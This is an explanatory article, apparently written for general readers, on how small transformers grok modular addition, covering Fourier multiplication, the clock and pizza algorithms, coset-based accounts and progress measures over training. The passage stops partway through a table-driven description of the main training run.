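# How Fourier features, low-rank weights and specialised attention heads emerge when small transformers grok

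## Modular addition, grokking and what "late" means

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on a fixed set of training examples. Accuracy on new examples usually improves along with training accuracy. In a grokking run, training accuracy reaches 100% early, but accuracy on the held-out test examples stays poor for thousands of further steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, before it climbs towards 100% too.

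Researchers mostly study grokking in small transformers, scaled-down versions of the networks behind large language models, because these are small enough to analyse in detail. Over a grokking run, the weights come to encode a few regular waves, the weight matrices act mainly along a few directions, and the components called attention heads develop different functions. Whether most of this happens late, in a clean-up after the training loss has fallen, depends partly on which of two quite different claims "late" refers to.

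### The task

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Given whole numbers a and b from 0 to P − 1, the network must predict (a + b) mod P, the remainder when a + b is divided by P. On a clock, where P = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2. Later work most often takes as its reference the version in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which sets P = 113. The paper trains on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tests on the rest.

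The input represents each symbol as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Nothing in this encoding marks the symbols as numbers, so 5 is no closer to 4 than to 90. A network can fit the training pairs by memorising each answer separately, but this barely helps it predict the rest of the table.

A network that has only memorised its training pairs can still score above chance on the test set, because a + b = b + a and a stored answer for (a, b) also serves for (b, a). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that such a network was right on test pairs that mirrored its training pairs but failed on pairs it had not seen in either order. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained on 20% of the pairs for P = 97 and report one run in which test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands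 of steps. They call this near chance, but chance among 97 answers is about 1%. The network in that run first adds the vectors for a and b, so its output cannot depend on their order. About a fifth of its test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, which would account for the whole plateau.

Whether generalisation is delayed depends on how much of the addition table is used for training. With P = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. At 60% or more, the training and test losses fell together, and at 10% or 20% the network had not generalised after 40,000 steps. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) fitted a formula to 384 configurations of a simpler network without attention and estimated that doubling the training data brings generalisation about four times sooner. This estimate is rough,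 because the formula leaves roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained.

### The first report

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on tables of this kind. Their best-known curve comes from division mod 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. The model showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and test loss rose until about then.

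Modular division is closely related to modular addition. Every non-zero number mod 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing means subtracting exponents. Leaving zero aside, the task is therefore the same in division mod 97 as in subtraction mod 96 for a network that receives only bare symbols.

That delay, however, is extreme by design. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and raised the training budget to a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. They also trained on 25% to 30% of the table for a different task, composing permutations of five objects. Removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%, while the time to 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

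When they plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular addition, projected onto a plane, the numbers in some cases formed a circle, which hinted at what later work would find.

### Inside a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer whose parts recur throughout the literature. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign.

An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 values, and the network adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position. Four attention heads then carry information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, where the answer will appear. Each head computes a score for every position, converts the scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors in those proportions. In the trained network, the equals sign's own share is only 0.1% to 0.4%, so one number,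 the split between a and b, effectively describes each head's proportions.

The result passes to 512 hidden neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its 128 inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Two matrices then convert the neurons' activations into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. Because the two matrices are applied in succession, they can be treated as a single matrix, their product, which is called the neuron-logit map and has 113 rows and 512 columns. A shortcut also carries the neurons' input directly to the output, but Nanda and colleagues could set it to zero without any loss of accuracy, and they leave it out of their analysis.

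The logits are converted into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, while the fully trained one reaches about 0.0000002 on the test pairs. Every step in these runs uses the whole training set, so an epoch (one pass through the data) is one step.

### Waves and stretches

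The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of P numbers, one for each input x from 0 to P − 1, as a sum of waves. The waves are cos(2πkx/P) and sin(2πkx/P), where the frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes over the range of x. For an odd P, k only needs to run from 1 to (P − 1)/2, since higher values repeat the same waves. With P = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and their sines and cosines plus a constant give exactly 113 terms.

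Multiplying a list by a wave entry by entry, adding up the products and scaling the total by 2/P gives the amount of that wave in the list. For example, with P = 5, multiplying the list (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) by the cosine of frequency 1 gives products that add up to 2.5, and 2.5 × 2/5 = 1. With the cosine of frequency 2, which is (1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81), the products add up to 0. The list is a pure wave of frequency 1. The list (2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) singles out the input 0 and contains both cosines in equal amounts. A list that singles out one input always spreads across all the frequencies, which is why Nanda and colleagues expected stored answers to look diffuse under the Fourier transform and a rule built on a few waves to look sparse.

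A sine and a cosine of the same frequency add up to one shifted wave, so He and colleagues describe each frequency by that wave's height (its magnitude) and its shift (its phase). For a matrix, one applies the transform along the dimension indexed by the numbers 0 to P − 1. A Fourier feature is a weight or activation that varies as a sine or cosine of the input number.

The singular values of a matrix do not depend on the order of its inputs. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular directions to directions that are also perpendicular, scaling each by some factor. These factors are the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Keeping only the larger singular value gives a matrix with 1.5 in all four entries. This matrix has rank one because it still scales (1,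 1) by 3 but sends (1, −1) to zero. Weights are approximately low-rank when a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

Low rank and Fourier features need not emerge together. The few directions that a low-rank matrix acts along may not resemble waves, and a matrix built only from waves can have high rank if it uses many frequencies. We therefore have to measure when singular values concentrate separately from when Fourier features appear.

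### Weight decay in one update

Each training step moves every weight in a direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. In PyTorch, the software in which Nanda and colleagues trained their networks, the rule takes this form, according to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026):

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (gradient term)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the decay coefficient. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before applying the gradient update. Without gradient updates, a weight halves in about 693 steps and shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000. Any weight that stays large through a plateau of that length does so because gradient updates keep offsetting the decay.

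*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced this rule, known as AdamW. The older method added a penalty on squared weights to the loss. With a rescaled coefficient, the two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. It divides the penalty's contribution too, so weights with large gradients decay less than others, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. AdamW shrinks all weights by the same proportion. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights.

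### Two senses of "late"

The fitting step of a grokking run is the training step at which training accuracy is near 100% and training loss has fallen. The grokking step is the step at which test accuracy crosses a stated threshold, which varies between studies. Manir and Rupa require 99% on both training and test data. Jeong, Kim and Hwang, who trained a one-hidden-layer network on permutations of five objects in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), require 100% on training data and 95% on test data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as the time to reach a threshold on test data divided by the time to reach the same threshold on training data, and warns that this ratio depends on the threshold.

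| Study | Task and share of pairs in training | Fitting step | Grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Division mod 97, 50% | Under 1,000 (close to perfect) | Close to 1,000,000 (same level) |
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition mod 113, 30% | About 1,400 (end of memorisation) | Around 10,000 (no exact threshold) |
| Manir and Rupa, transformers | Addition mod 97, 20% | 2,000 to 4,000 (99%) | 32,000 to 80,000 (99%) |
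| Jeong and colleagues | Permutations of five objects, 40% | By 390 (100%) | Median 64,050 (95%) |

In all four rows the fitting step comes very early. In Manir and Rupa's five transformer runs, 89% to 97% of the steps up to the grokking step come after the fitting step. Their reported steps are all multiples of 2,000, which suggests that they recorded accuracy only every 2,000 steps, so the true fitting steps may be even earlier.

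A "late" change in the weights can mean one that comes after the fitting step or one that comes only around and after the grokking step. The first meaning is much weaker, since any change that is not over in the first few per cent of the run satisfies it. Nanda and colleagues divide their main run into memorisation (up to step 1,400), circuit formation (up to step 9,400) and clean-up (up to step 14,000), with the sharp fall in test loss during clean-up. If some property of the weights were half-way to its final value at step 5,000, the change would be late in the weak sense, because the training loss fell thousands of steps earlier. It would be early in the strong sense, because clean-up would still be more than 4,000 steps away. Evidence that a change comes after the training loss has fallen therefore does not show that it comes in the clean-up phase.

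The phases also don't match exactly across studies. He and colleagues, working with P = 23 and a network without attention, also find memorisation first, but they divide what follows into two stages of generalisation. Their test loss drops sharply in the first of these stages, whereas Nanda and colleagues place the sharp drop in the last phase before the network settles. "The final phase" can therefore refer to different events in different studies.

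Accuracy curves cannot show how much of the internal change happens late, because they barely move on the plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers instead work out what the finished network computes, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to weights saved during training. Such a measure tracks the growth of the finished mechanism but can miss any structure that formed and then disappeared. Within that limit, it can show how much of the total change in Fourier features, singular values and attention-head roles is complete by the fitting step, how much builds up on the plateau, and how much is left for clean-up. The view that most of the change is a late clean-up can be right only if the clean-up share is the largest.

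## The Fourier algorithm that the trained network ends up with

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained adds 50 and 80 mod 113 by converting both numbers to angles, adding the angles, and comparing the total with the angle of every possible answer. It does this in parallel at five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication because the network adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines.

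### The three steps

For a given frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number x then has the angle wx, which marks the point (cos(wx), sin(wx)) on the unit circle. The algorithm runs as follows at each key frequency.

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

2. The attention heads and hidden neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

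 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The neuron-logit map gives each candidate answer c the score

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

 and adds up the scores from the five frequencies.

The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles, so 130 and 17 have the same angle at every frequency. The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

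Step 2 is the hard step for a network because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so an ordinary matrix multiplication is enough.

### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, each unit is a rotation of 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. Once full turns are subtracted, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is equivalent to 38.2°, exactly the angle of 17. But 25 is at 35.0°, only 3.2° away, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

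The table gives the scores of 17 and two wrong answers when all five frequencies count equally.

| Frequency | c = 17 (right) | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The same problem arises at every frequency, because the circle always has 113 points and the right answer always has two neighbours 3.2° away that score only about 0.0015 less. But the neighbours change with the frequency. For example, the neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25 at frequency 14, and 59 and 88 at frequency 35. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency therefore usually scores much lower at another.

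With all five frequencies, the closest wrong answers are 1 and 33, which trail the correct answer by about 2.4. A network with a single frequency would need to make its cosine more than 1,500 times larger to get the same lead, and weight decay penalises weights that large.

### Evidence in the trained weights

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the embedding matrix, where only six of the 56 frequencies have appreciable size. Later parts of the network make significant use of only five of these, so finding a Fourier feature in the embedding does not prove that the network computes with it.

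The neuron-logit map gives a sharper test of step 3. If the step is right, each column of the map should be a mixture of ten patterns, the cosine and sine of wc at each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from these patterns with an error of less than 0.55% of the map's size, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The map therefore has a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113.

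For each of the ten patterns, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations sets how strongly the pattern appears in the logits. According to step 2, these sums should vary with a and b as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Across the ten sums, the predicted wave explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of these, explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Forty-four of these neurons correspond to frequency 14, and the neuron-logit map connects them almost exclusively to the frequency-14 sine and cosine of the answer.

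A good fit can still miss what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the computation and measuring the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss (2.4 × 10⁻⁷ before the change) |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
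| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that the map reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. The network works with the ten directions alone, but without them its loss is higher than the loss from guessing evenly over all the answers (about 4.7). Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss markedly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The losses in the middle rows are all practically zero, so the improvements there, of up to 80%, are best read as showing that the discarded parts were unnecessary.

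These figures come from one main network, but Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other depths, primes and amounts of training data. The ablations test the network's output more severely than they test step 2. They establish that the neurons carry cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), but they don't settle how the network forms the products.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm described above the "clock" and described an alternative. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight a and b equally for every input. In the second kind, only the hidden neurons could compute anything nonlinear before the logits.

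Ordinary attention can multiply, because its proportions depend on the input and they scale vectors that also depend on the input. Fixed attention can only add the vectors for a and b. Adding two points on a circle gives

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint of the two points therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network still has to double the half-angle. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t, and two ReLU neurons (the kind that output zero for negative inputs) together produce an absolute value. The score for an answer c comes out as approximately

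|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints that belong to one answer fall in two opposite slices of a disc.

The clock and pizza algorithms both give the right answer the highest score, but in the pizza algorithm that score also depends on how far apart a and b are. With P = 113, a pizza network with five equally weighted frequencies would give 17 a score of 5 for the input 65 + 65 and only about 3.9 for 50 + 80. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, so it has no direction from which the network can work out the answer. A second frequency helps because the same pair is rarely opposite on both circles.

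Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends only on a − b and near 1 if a − b has no effect on it. It was 0.17 in their example network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When they blended fixed and learned attention, networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share.

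The fixed-attention network also had three extra circles in its embedding, each at twice the frequency of one of the three main circles. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, so the extra circles perform best where the main ones fail. They contributed little to the final answers, however. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the three extra ones alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to compensate for the main circles' failures and later lose this role because of weight decay. If so, they are temporary structure of the kind that a measure built from the finished mechanism can miss.

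Clean circles were also less common than either algorithm's name suggests. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had nearly pure waves in the four main directions of their embeddings, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The threshold for "nearly pure" was strict, but some of the embeddings that missed it formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind those embeddings for later study.

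Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. A true clock would place them on the rim of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

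The finding weakens the claim that attention completes the multiplication before the neurons receive their inputs. It does not by itself explain why the two example networks differed so much in distance irrelevance, which describes their outputs. The dispute matters less than one might expect for tracking the circuit over training. The extra factor in the pizza algorithm averages about 0.64 over all pairs with the same sum, so keeping only the waves in a + b still leaves a signal that identifies the right answer.

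### Majority voting across phases

He and colleagues studied networks without attention, which add the vectors for a and b before they reach the hidden neurons. Any multiplication must therefore happen in the neurons. Most of the structural results come from networks with 512 neurons trained on the whole addition table for P = 23, so there was no test set and hence no grokking.

Each neuron in the trained network responds to a and b through a wave of one frequency with some phase φ, and it writes to the logits a wave of the same frequency with phase 2φ. To analyse this, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. A neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is then proportional to

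cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The term cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest at the right answer, but the two terms that contain φ can be largest at any answer, so a single neuron is unreliable. However, the phases within each frequency group are spread almost evenly around the circle, and an even spread makes the terms containing φ cancel when the neurons' contributions are added. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

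The squared cosine in front does not cancel. It has the same origin as the pizza's extra factor, and multiplying it out shows what it does:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

Each frequency therefore supports the wrong answers 2a and 2b half as strongly as it supports a + b. When the network uses all the frequencies equally, the scores of the other wrong answers level out, but the peaks at 2a and 2b remain. For 3 + 9 mod 23, the right answer 12 scores highest, and 6 and 18 rise half as far above the rest as 12 does. Larger weights widen the gap between 12 and the other answers until 12 gets almost all the probability.

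A test supports replacing ReLU with squaring in the analysis. ReLU equals half of x plus half of |x|, and if the phases are balanced, the x part cancels too. He and colleagues trained networks with ReLU, then replaced it with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is roughly chance for 23 answers. These networks thus depend on the kind of operation that the pizza algorithm needs.

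### One template for all of these networks

The networks of He and colleagues use all 11 frequencies available for P = 23, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses only 5 of 56. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced this difference to the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, but the researchers say they do not know why.

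Their unifying account starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number theory result about recovering a number from its remainders. In addition mod 66, a sine and cosine of frequency 11 repeat every six numbers, so their values give only the remainder after division by 6. Frequency 6 gives the remainder after division by 11. If the first remainder is 5 and the second is 3, the number must be 47. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer under the theorem is the one number in both cosets.

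A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so each frequency groups the numbers only approximately. At frequency 14, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 sit next to each other on the circle, and a neuron that responds strongly to 17 responds almost as strongly to its neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. On their account, each neuron in the first layer is active only when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset, and the network finds the answer by combining cosets from several frequencies.

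They also proved a bound on how many frequencies this takes, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, if each frequency contributes a cosine of height 1, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer scores at least 0.4 higher than every wrong one. When they trained clock, pizza and attention-free networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. With a modulus of 66, the networks also favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

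McCracken and colleagues treat clock and pizza circuits as different implementations of one template. The template is compatible with most of what Zhong's team measured because it is a coarser description, which does not specify how the network forms its products or how its scores depend on a − b. The claim that clock circuits do not occur in practice does not follow from the template.

The accounts of individual neurons also conflict less than they first appear to. Nanda and colleagues fitted neurons' outputs with products of waves, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to first-layer neurons with a wave in a plus a wave in b. Passing a sum of two waves through ReLU creates products, so both fits can be good. The remaining dispute is over how much of the multiplication attention has done before the neurons act. In all the accounts, the important part of the final score is a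 sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)).

### Permutations and other groups

The numbers mod 113 form a group under addition, meaning a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone. The permutations of five objects form another group, with 120 elements, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. These permutations don't fit naturally on a circle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use representations instead. A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements.

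For modular addition, the matrix for x can be a rotation through the angle wx, with entries cos(wx), −sin(wx), sin(wx) and cos(wx). Fourier features are therefore the entries of representation matrices, with one representation for each frequency. In the general algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. To score each answer c, it multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the character, is largest when the final product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For rotations, the character is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the earlier score.

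Chughtai and colleagues tested this on permutations of five objects, using a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The sign representation is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its character is the number of objects that c sends to the right place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer one swap away scores 2.

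When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with their best approximation from these two characters, the test loss fell by 70%. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with one dimension for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix. The sign representation appeared at around step 250 and the standard one at around step 50,000.

According to McCracken and colleagues, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits built on cosets. One example of a coset is the set of 24 permutations of five objects that send the first object to the third place. A neuron could respond to whether a permutation belongs to such a set without computing a matrix product.

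The logits cannot be used to distinguish between these two accounts. The number of objects that c sends to the right place equals the number of cosets of this kind that contain both c and the right answer, and subtracting one gives the character of the standard representation. A network built on such cosets could therefore produce exactly the logits that the representation account predicts. Even finding the matrix for the combined permutation in the neurons' activations would not distinguish the accounts, because its entries are weighted sums of coset memberships. The disagreement is about how the neurons compute these quantities, much as it is with the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group, but they did not test groups between the two extremes of modular addition and permutations.

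Neither account predicts which features a particular network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues found that the choice, number and order of representations varied between random seeds, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations as something researchers discover only after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies theoretically whether networks find these representations for any finite group.

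### Multiplication and modular polynomials

Furuta and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on modular polynomials, which include multiplication as well as addition. According to Nguyen's summary in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the networks used "all frequencies" with no clear sparse structure, unlike those trained on addition.

A network with a flat spectrum like this may still have Fourier features. Multiplication modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents, just as division amounts to subtracting them. A network could therefore run the addition algorithm on the exponents, with weights that are pure waves when the numbers are listed in order of exponent. A sine and cosine pair that has a single frequency in that order has exactly the same combined strength at every frequency in the usual order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its spectrum looks flat. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues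 (2024) found these exponents, known as discrete logarithms, in weights they derived analytically for networks with a squaring activation.

The same caution applies to the division task that made grokking famous. Anyone looking for Fourier features in a network trained on this task has to put the inputs in the right order before applying the transform.

Multiplication modulo a composite number is harder to describe because some elements have no inverse. For example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both equal 2 modulo 6, so one cannot undo multiplication by 2, and the numbers do not form a group under multiplication. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to moduli that are products of distinct primes, using representations that apply locally to parts of the multiplication table.

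## When the Fourier circuit forms: the measured timeline

Once we know how the finished network adds two numbers, we can trace when it learned the method. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well each earlier version of the network performed with only the key frequencies, how well it performed without them, and how sparse its weights were under the Fourier transform. Most of the change in these measures came at different times, so the date of the Fourier circuit's formation depends on which measure is used.

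### Restricted and excluded loss

Two of the measures are losses computed from altered logits. For each candidate answer, the original logits for all 12,769 pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table. A Fourier transform over a and b rewrites this table as a sum of products, each a wave in a times a wave in b. At each frequency w, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) together use four of these products, so the five key frequencies use 20.

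Nanda and colleagues compute the restricted loss by keeping only these 20 products and a constant, and setting everything else to zero. This loss is low if the key frequencies are enough to answer correctly. They compute the excluded loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect a network that has only memorised. A network that relies on the Fourier algorithm should do badly without them.

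The excluded loss rises only when the logits without the key frequencies become worse at picking out the right answer. Growth in the key frequencies does not change it directly. Suppose the right answer to a training pair leads every other answer by 15, and the key frequencies contribute nothing to this lead. The excluded loss is then about 0.00003, and it stays there if the key frequencies grow and add another 5 to the lead. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays near zero, the key frequencies must now supply some of the lead that the rest of the logits used to supply.

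The restricted loss follows the growth of the key frequencies, but it can remain high after those frequencies alone give the right answers. If they gave the right answer a logit 1 higher than every other answer's on all pairs, accuracy would be 100%, but the loss would be 3.7, not far below the 4.7 that comes from guessing. It therefore helps that Nanda and colleagues also plotted accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. During training, this accuracy was higher than the intact network's, so the network could already generalise better than its test accuracy suggested, and the other frequencies were lowering its accuracy.

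Whether most of a fall in loss happens early or late also depends on the scale. The finished network's restricted loss of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a lead of about 21, if the lead is the same for every pair and every wrong answer. At half that lead, the loss is about 0.003. Nearly the whole fall therefore happens in the first half of the lead's growth on a linear scale, but about 59% of it happens in the second half on a logarithmic scale.

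Like any measure built from the finished mechanism, both losses can miss a frequency that the network used for a while and then dropped, because it would count as part of the rest. Nanda and colleagues tried a variant that does not need a list of the final network's frequencies. They removed each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss. The curves looked broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the network relied heavily on some other single frequency along the way.

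### Gini coefficient and inverse participation ratio

The other two measures describe how unevenly strength is distributed over frequencies. For a list of N strengths s₁ to s_N, the Gini coefficient is

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all sᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the frequencies have equal strength. If five of 56 frequencies have equal strength and the rest have none, it is 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding matrix and the neuron-logit map, measuring each frequency's strength over the whole matrix.

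The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

IPR = (sum of all sᵢ⁴) / (sum of all sᵢ²)²

The measure is 1 if a single entry holds all the strength and 1/N if N entries share it equally. He and colleagues computed it separately for each neuron's input and output weights, then averaged the results.

Whether the strengths are measured for each neuron or for the whole matrix matters more than which formula is used. In the networks that He and colleagues trained on the whole addition table, each neuron has one frequency, but the neurons together cover all 11. The average IPR per neuron is therefore high, while a Gini coefficient for the whole matrix would be low, since no frequency stands out.

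The IPR also depends on a wave's phase if sines and cosines have separate entries in the list. A pure cosine has an IPR of 1, but the same wave shifted by an eighth of a cycle is half cosine and half sine, so its IPR is 1/2. Small differences in average IPR can reflect phases or conventions, and values from different studies are not directly comparable.

Neither measure can show whether a network uses the frequencies in its weights. The sixth frequency in the main network's embedding counts towards the Gini coefficient even though later parts of the network barely use it. Nor does a network have to be very sparse to generalise. Nanda and colleagues trained three networks with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training (here with a probability of one half), in place of weight decay. All three exceeded 99.95% test accuracy, and cosines at their key frequencies explained 86%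 to 89% of the variance in their logits. Their Gini coefficients, however, were far below those of the networks trained with weight decay:

| Training | Gini, embedding matrix | Gini, neuron-logit map |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (21 networks of various sizes and primes) | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.91 |
| Dropout of one half (3 networks) | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.49 to 0.56 |

Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation, and that these networks may also have needed longer training. Either way, a late rise in sparsity does not by itself show that the ability to generalise also rose late.

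### The main run

In the main run, with P = 113, 30% of the pairs and 40,000 epochs of training, the measures moved as follows.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Share of the 14,000 epochs | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
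| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Gini coefficients | Almost flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls together with the training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs the training and test losses hardly change, but the excluded loss climbs, so the parts of the logits outside the key frequencies are no longer enough to predict the training answers. The restricted loss begins to fall in the same period. The test loss drops only after epoch 9,400.

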